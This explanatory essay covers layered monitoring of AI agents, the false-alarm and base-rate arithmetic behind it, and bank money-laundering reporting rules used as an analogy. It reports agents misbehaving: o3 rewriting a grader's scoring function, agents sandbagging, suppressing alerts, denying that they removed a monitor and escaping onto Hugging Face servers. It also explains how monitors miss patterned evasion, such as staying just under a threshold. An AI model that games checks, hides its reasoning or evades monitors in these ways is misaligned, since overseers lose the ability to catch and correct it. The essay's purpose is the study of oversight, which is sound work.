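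Suppose a coding agent that is supposed to repair a test finds another team's access key and uses it to get past a restriction.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. While a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small program that checks them for a particular pattern. The probe reads these activations as the agent writes the command that uses the key, but it produces a score without an explanation. It forwards items it scores as suspicious, along with 5% of those it scores as harmless.

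Layer 1 is a reviewer, a model that judges items sent by the probes. In the example, it would have to decide whether the user had given permission to use the key. If the case still looks suspicious, it goes to layer 2, an agent that can investigate instead of giving a single verdict. Layer 3 is an automated investigation that draws on further records, which might show whether the other team had shared the key when the agent's conversation may not. Any remaining cases go to a human responder, who decides whether to stop the agent, revoke the key or close the case.

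This order puts the cheapest check first. A company might want that because using a second language model to check everything for reward hacking is slow and very expensive, according to *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) by Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models' internals. Reward hacking means earning a reward by a shortcut, such as stealing a test's answer key, instead of doing the task. A probe needs little extra computing because the model has already produced the activations.

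Goodfire found a signal of reward hacking with a simple subtraction, using made-up coding examples:

direction = average activations when cheating − average activations when not cheating

The further a model's activations lie in this direction, the more likely the model is to be cheating. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning missed, and that the probes also worked well on data outside their training set. This matters if agents learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning or tamper with their transcripts as some did in July.

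But a probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, or something similar. The March monitor read whole sessions, whatever they contained. In the layered system, an item that the probes wrongly clear has a 95% chance of never reaching the reviewer. Because of the 5% sample, later layers may still detect kinds of misbehaviour that the probes miss.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested its monitoring on records of past incidents. The monitor flagged 79.6% of them as urgent and 90.3% for ordinary security review. The second figure presumably includes the urgent cases, since the two add up to more than 100%. These figures measure what share of known incidents raise an alert, but not what share of alerts are real, because the records contain no harmless activity for the monitor to flag by mistake.

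Three reviewer models flagged 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6% of incidents. The highest rate matches the overall figure for urgent flags, which suggests that the overall figure measures only the reviewer's performance, not the full monitoring process from the probes to a person. If so, it doesn't count incidents as missed when the probes would have kept them from reaching the reviewer.

The smallest set of incidents that could produce all these percentages is 93, with 84 flagged for review and 74 flagged as urgent. With a set of that size, the true rate of urgent flags could be anywhere from about 70% to 87% because of chance alone. The gap between the weakest and strongest reviewers is far too large to be due to chance.

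*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found ways to improve a reviewer besides using a better model. Giving a weak monitor more computing time to reason made it better at checking a strong agent, especially when it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped, provided the monitor received the reasoning behind the answers. An overseer who asks an agent about its conduct usually gets only the answer, as in the October case where the agent denied having removed a monitor.

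Recorded incidents are a selective test because they leave out any that no person or monitor noticed, which are probably the hardest to catch. OpenAI also uses simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current traffic, which can cover some of that gap. GovAI warns that simulated attacks are informative only if they resemble what a misaligned model would really do.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. In the actual incident, the agents had about two days between first running code on Hugging Face's servers and being shut out. The quick alert is encouraging, but the system's designers already knew how the attack had unfolded, and a different attack might take longer to detect. An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it, and the alerts that an agent suppressed on 3 October did not.

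Half an hour may also be too long if an agent can do harm quickly, for example by deleting a database. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, monitoring is one of several protections, alongside training models to behave well, isolating them from other systems and blocking some actions outright. Isolation and blocking can limit what an agent does before anyone has read the alert.

### More false alarms than real catches

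In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. The report appears to be based on *How reliably can AI audit AI?* by Hall and Thompson, published on 15 October 2026.

Hall and Thompson tested five models as auditors, from the older GPT-5 nano to GPT-6 Astra, on agLoading logs that METR (2025) had human reviewers label for misbehaviour. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs. At a threshold where auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless logs, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately hides what it can do.

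Some reward hacking was easy to recognise. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a coding contest. The model noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, and changed the scoring function to give every submission full marks. All the auditors agreed with the human label. Seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, but METR had found that monitors needed it to detect sandbagging well, which often leaves no visible trace in an agent's output.

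These catch rates may not carry over to ordinary work. METR notes that its collection contains few natural examples of worrying behaviour, and that they lack variety. Most of the sandbagging cases came from models told to sabotage a task, and the instruction was then edited out of their reasoning.

The ratio of false alarms to catches depends heavily on the base rate of bad logs. Three false alarms for every two catches means that 40% of flagged logs are bad. If the auditor catches 98% of bad logs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, about 3.3% of all logs must be bad to produce that ratio. At the base rate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier, only about 2% of the logs that auditor flags would be bad. An overseer should therefore expect a much worse ratio than the reported one when misbehaviour is rare.

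Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An overseer can correct such an estimate for the auditor's mistakes:

share of logs that are bad = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the auditor above flags 8% of all logs. The estimated share of bad logs is 0.03 ÷ 0.93, or 3.2%, and nobody has to work out which alerts were real. However, the overseer needs an accurate false alarm rate. If the rate is actually 6%, the estimate falls to 2.2%. When only one log in 1,000 is bad, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false alarm rate can double the estimate or reduce it to almost nothing.

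### How much work reaches people

For a given number of real cases, the work that reaches people depends on precision:

human hours = real cases reaching people × hours per case ÷ precision

Halving the precision therefore doubles the hours. The following example uses OpenAI's order of layers and its 5% sample, but the other numbers are assumptions. A company checks a million items a month, of which 100 are bad, and a person needs half an hour to review each case.

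The probes are assumed to catch 78% of bad items and wrongly flag 1% of good ones. These figures come from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different low-compute first check, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation it has just had. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. That result concerns misuse by users, so it is only a stand-in for the probes' catch rate. The reviewer is assumed to catch 80% and wrongly flag 5%, like the auditors tested on sandbagging. The last two layers are each assumed to catch 90% and wrongly flag 5%, and all the layers are assumed to make their mistakes independently.

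| Stage | Items left | Bad items among them | Precision | Hours if people took over here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 500,000 |
| After the probes, with the 5% sample | 59,573 | 79 | 0.13% | 29,787 |
| After the reviewer | 3,038 | 63 | 2.1% | 1,519 |
| After the investigating agent | 206 | 57 | 28% | 103 |
| After the automated investigation | 59 | 51 | 87% | 29 |

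One person could handle the final 59 cases in less than a week. If the reviewer were the only filter, the company would need about ten people working full time, and 98% of what they read would be false alarms. Hospital staff who get mostly false alarms have often stopped responding to them.

However, 49 of the 100 bad items never reach a person, even though no layer misses more than 22% of the bad items it checks. The catch rates multiply, so each extra layer loses some real cases along with the false alarms. This is why GovAI wants companies to report what share of simulated attacks reaches human review, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged simulated attacks, but later filters can discard flagged items.

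The later layers' false alarm rates greatly affect the workload. If the last two layers wrongly flag 20% of good items instead of 5%, people receive 170 cases instead of 59, and the work grows from 29 hours to 85. Only 51 cases are real either way, so precision falls to 30%.

The assumption that the layers err independently is doubtful, because they examine many of the same records. If every layer flags the same harmless items, more false alarms will reach people than the table shows. More real cases may reach them too, because earlier layers have often already missed the ones that a later layer would miss.

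In this example, the 5% sample makes up 83% of what the reviewer reads but catches only about one of the 22 bad items that the probes miss. Six of the seven false alarms that reach people also come from the sample. It is an inefficient way to catch individual cases, but is easier to justify as a check for blind spots in the probes.

### Why findings stay out of the reward

When monitors catch an agent misbehaving during training, OpenAI keeps the individual findings out of training rewards to avoid teaching its models to hide misbehaviour or evade the monitors.

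Suppose an agent cheats in 100 training runs and the monitor catches 80. If penalties removed only the kinds of cheating that the monitor recognises, alerts would fall from 80 to zero, but the agent would still cheat in 20 runs and the monitor would miss all of them.

OpenAI has sometimes accidentally graded models' reasoning during training, including GPT-5.4 mini's. It found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

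Goodfire suggests that developers use the findings in other ways, by pausing a training run when cheating appears and by finding the impossible tasks and faulty graders that encourage it. Repairing a faulty grader removes the reason to cheat in every run, including those the monitor missed. If a company chooses between versions of a model by counting alerts, some pressure to evade the monitor remains, because a version that hides its misbehaviour will look better. But a company makes that choice only a few times, while a training reward acts on every graded attempt.

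## Bank reporting rules, and what filters let through

Each layer of OpenAI's monitoring misses some real cases, and the misses do more damage if they follow a pattern that someone can learn. For more than fifty years, American banks have dealt with people who study their filters. The banks watch for money laundering, moving criminal money so that it looks legal, and report some of their customers' transactions to the government. The overseers are police and tax investigators, and the reporting rules determine what they receive.

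### What banks report, and how much of it anyone opens

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. It must also file a suspicious activity report when a transaction, generally of $5,000 or more, looks like it might involve a crime. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, keeps both kinds of report in a database that other agencies can search. Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

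Investigators open few of the cash reports. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open 5.4% of the 167 million reports that businesses filed from 2014 to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some agencies also download the data to their own systems. Including those systems, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the reports filed over the ten years during 2023.

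These counts are a rough measure of how much the reports are used. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or read the main facts on a results page without opening the report. In 2023 agencies opened 52% of the cash reports that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all cash reports. But some officials said reports with that many parties tend to produce false matches.

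An unopened cash report also differs from an ignored hospital alert, because nobody has to respond when it arrives. Investigators mostly search the database for a name they already have, so a report takes up a bank's time but doesn't need an investigator's attention until a search finds it. Of the agencies GAO asked, 91% said cash reports were important to their work.

Suspicious activity reports work more like alerts. In fiscal 2025, the criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened 11.7% of its new investigations from a report in FinCEN's database. Of these, 89% began with a suspicious activity report and 9% with a cash report, so only about 1% of the branch's new investigations began with a cash report.

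GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) points out that law enforcement agencies usually don't record how useful the reports were, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. Without that feedback, a bank has little basis for deciding what to stop reporting.

### Why banks report too much

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how banks report suspected money laundering to a government. A bank can pay to check a transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transfer is laundering. It then decides whether to file a report, which can't convey how suspicious the bank is. The government chooses how hard to investigate reported and unreported transfers. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for reporting innocent customers.

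These numbers are invented, but they fit the model's equations. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank then finds 10,800 transfers suspicious, and 900 of them are laundering. Of the other 89,200, 100 are laundering. Checking a transfer costs the bank $10 and filing a report costs $100. If the bank reports only the transfers it finds suspicious, the government's best policy is to investigate hard enough to learn the truth about 74% of reported transfers and 1% of unreported ones.

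The bank will report even a transfer that looks innocent if

chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of filing

With these numbers, 1/892 × 1/100 × fine exceeds $100 once the fine for a missed case passes about $8.9 million, and the bank then reports everything. If the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not checking at all.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering uncovered, of 1,000 cases |
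|---|---|---|---|
| Below $26,000 | Nothing | No reports | 89 |
| $231,000 to $8.9 million | Suspicious transfers | 8.3% | 670 |
| Above $8.9 million | Everything | 1% | 89 |

Between $26,000 and $231,000, the model has no stable outcome in which each side sticks to one choice.

The government learns the truth about 8,920 transfers in every row of the table. When reports single out the suspicious transfers, it can concentrate on those and uncover 670 cases of laundering. When the bank reports everything or nothing, the government has to spread the same number of successful investigations evenly across all transfers, and uncovers only 89.

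Takáts recommends lowering fines or charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the banking industry, so banks as a group would lose nothing, but each bank would still have a reason not to file needlessly. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates unreported transfers harder and a given fine puts more pressure on the bank.

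American data from 1996 to 2004 fit the model loosely. Fines and reports rose steeply, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks increasingly believed they should file more reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But prosecutors' priorities may also have changed after the September 2001 attacks, and a few years of national totals aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

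However, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that Italian banks filed more reports after the authorities inspected them, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can therefore produce useful information as well as noise. This is consistent with the model, in which raising a very low fine to a moderate one improves reporting.

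Its worst case also depends on every report looking the same. If banks could attach a reliable suspicion score, investigators could start with the most suspicious of 100,000 reports. An AI monitor can often provide such a score. But if an organisation blames its safety team for every miss and never for a false alarm, the team has the same incentive as the bank and will probably lower the threshold for raising alerts.

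### Deposits under the threshold, and payments nobody monitored

The cash rule has a different weakness, which is that its threshold is public. A person with $45,000 in drug money could pay in $9,000 on each of five days without triggering a cash report. Banks must add together a customer's cash transactions within a day, but that doesn't catch deposits on different days. US law therefore makes it an offence to split transactions to avoid a report (known as structuring), even if the money is legal.

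A threshold that people can evade may still be useful. Some people split deposits to avoid the cash rule, which is called structuring, but this leaves a pattern that banks can report under the second, vaguer rule. According to GAO, financial institutions flagged structuring in suspicious activity reports more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023. A bank has to look at several deposits together to see the pattern, just as some harm shows only across several agents' logs.

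Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports but let larger deposits go unreported. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have removed at least 90% of cash reports every year since 2014.

Some of those reports do appear in criminal cases. The IRS says the median amounts on the cash reports used in its investigations were between $12,000 and $12,543. Nearly half of the investigations its criminal branch opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a cash report under $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. But these figures don't show that the investigations depended on the reports. In the GAO survey, an estimated 64% of agencies could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports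 instead.

A Senate bill would raise the threshold to $30,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) criticised FinCEN for leaving the reporting thresholds out of a proposed reform. By September the Treasury was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

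A filter can also miss whole types of transaction. TD Bank's automatic monitoring excluded domestic electronic payments through the automated clearinghouse, most cheques and many other transactions. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the Justice Department. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023, one of them with help from five employees. The bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.8 billion.

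TD Bank's monitoring barely changed from 2014 to 2022 despite known faults, partly because the bank wanted to keep costs flat, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. The bank monitored only 8% of its transaction volume, and its alerts came only from that share, so making them more precise would not have revealed the gap. Comparing a list of everything the bank processed with a list of what it monitored would have revealed it immediately.

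### How often an inspector has to check

An inspector can deter violations without checking every case. Suppose a violator gains g if nobody checks and loses F if caught, and the inspector checks a randomly chosen share q of cases. The violator's average gain is

(1 − q) × g − q × F

The incentive to break the rule disappears when q, the share of cases checked, equals g ÷ (g + F), where g is the gain from breaking the rule and F is the penalty. If g is 1 and F is 9, checking 10% of cases is enough. Doubling the penalty to 18 lowers the required rate to about 5%, while raising the gain to 9 with the penalty still at 9 increases it to 50%.

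Economists call this an inspection game because the inspector also responds to incentives. If everyone obeys the rule, checking looks like a waste of money, but if the inspector then stops checking, violations become profitable again. If a check costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50 when it finds a violation, checking pays for itself only while more than 2% of cases are violations. An organisation that wants a lower violation rate has to set its audit rate in advance and keep to it even after a long run of clean results.

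The 10% rate also depends on the inspector recognising every violation. An inspector who recognises half of them has to check 20% of cases. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. An inspector with that success rate would have to check about 74% of cases to achieve the same deterrence, and one who recognised fewer than a tenth of violations couldn't achieve it even by checking every case.

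### What a random audit can find

Random audits can also find problems among items that the filter passed as harmless, whether or not they deter anyone. If the overseer samples 5% of those items, the share OpenAI takes of what its probes clear, the chance of picking at least one of n independent bad items is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that the sample contains at least one bad item is about 51% when there are 14 bad items and 95% when there are 59. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad items they open, the chance of finding at least one falls to 30% with 14 and 78% with 59.

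A single catastrophic act has only a 5% chance of entering the sample, and the reviewer may see it after the harm is done. Random audits are therefore much better at finding recurring behaviour than at stopping a rare disaster. An organisation needs to check every action that could cause a disaster, such as deleting a live database, before the agent takes it, or prevent the agent from taking it.

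The formula also requires the bad items to be independent. If an agent takes 59 bad actions in one session and the overseer samples whole sessions, the chance of finding any of them is 5%. Sampling individual actions avoids this problem, but reviewers may then lack the context to see why an action is bad.

In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, the monitor passed 98,911 as harmless, including ten bad ones. Auditing 5% of the passed actions would take about 14 hours at ten seconds each, compared with three hours for all the alerts, and would have a 40% chance of including at least one of the bad actions. The overseer can use the time better by sampling risky types of action more heavily, as long as every type still has some chance of being selected.

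### Whether AI agents respond as launderers do

Launderers can learn about a penalty and change their plans. The deterrence calculation applies to an AI agent only if the prospect of a penalty affects what the agent does. Some agents do seem to take expected checks into account, but those that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive the model they expected to check them. Expecting a check can lead an agent to hide what it does instead of complying, just as the cash rule leads some people to split their deposits.

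Training can have a similar effect even if the agent doesn't expect to be monitored. If a monitor flags any command that deletes more than 100 files, and a developer lowers the reward for flagged runs, runs in which the agent happens to delete 90 files at a time keep their full reward. Training therefore makes deleting files in smaller batches more common. Unlike a launderer, who has to learn the rule before avoiding it, the agent doesn't need to know that the threshold exists or intend to evade it.

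During training, the inspection formula applies to rewards. If a shortcut earns 1 extra point when it goes unnoticed and loses 9 when an audit catches it, it lowers the average reward once audits catch more than 10% of its uses. Training should then make the shortcut rarer, except for any version that the auditors fail to recognise.

Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July 2026. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, which METR has not evaluated.

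Attackers can also target the overseers. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point to bribery, coercion and disgruntled insiders as threats that security researchers have tended to neglect. The TD Bank employees who helped launderers show that a filter's own staff can help people evade it.

### Secrecy, changing thresholds and random audits

Keeping a filter's rules secret makes it harder for people to stay just inside them. According to Takáts, the government left the word "suspicious" vague partly for this reason. But a bank that isn't sure what counts as suspicious may file extra reports to be safe, which makes the crying wolf problem worse. Outside researchers can't check secret rules for gaps, and any insider can leak the rules. Secrecy is especially weak when the filter affects training, because the model can learn the rule from its rewards, as in the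 file-deletion example.

Changing the threshold can catch people who rely on the old one. FinCEN now requires some money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). An authority could also make the threshold unpredictable. If it drew a new one at random each day between $5,000 and $10,000, a $9,000 deposit would trigger a report 80% of the time. People could still avoid reports by staying below $5,000, but they would need more deposits to move the same amount.

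Lower thresholds bring in many more innocent transactions. GAO calculated that doubling the thresholds in 2018 would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21%. Frequent threshold changes also make trends harder to read. If alerts double in the month after an organisation lowers its threshold, the overseer can't immediately tell whether agents are behaving worse.

Random audits still work if an organisation publishes its 5% rate, because the rate doesn't show which items will be checked. But agents must not be able to predict or influence the selection, and the sample has to come from a complete record of activity. An audit of only the transactions TD Bank monitored would have missed the same 92% that its filter missed.

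Auditing a sample of the items that filters let through takes hours of work on harmless items and intrudes on the privacy of people whom nobody had reason to suspect. Reviewers may also become worse at spotting bad items when they rarely see them, which is known as the prevalence effect. Planting known bad items in the sample would give reviewers practice and measure how many they recognise. An organisation needs that measurement before it can choose an audit rate.
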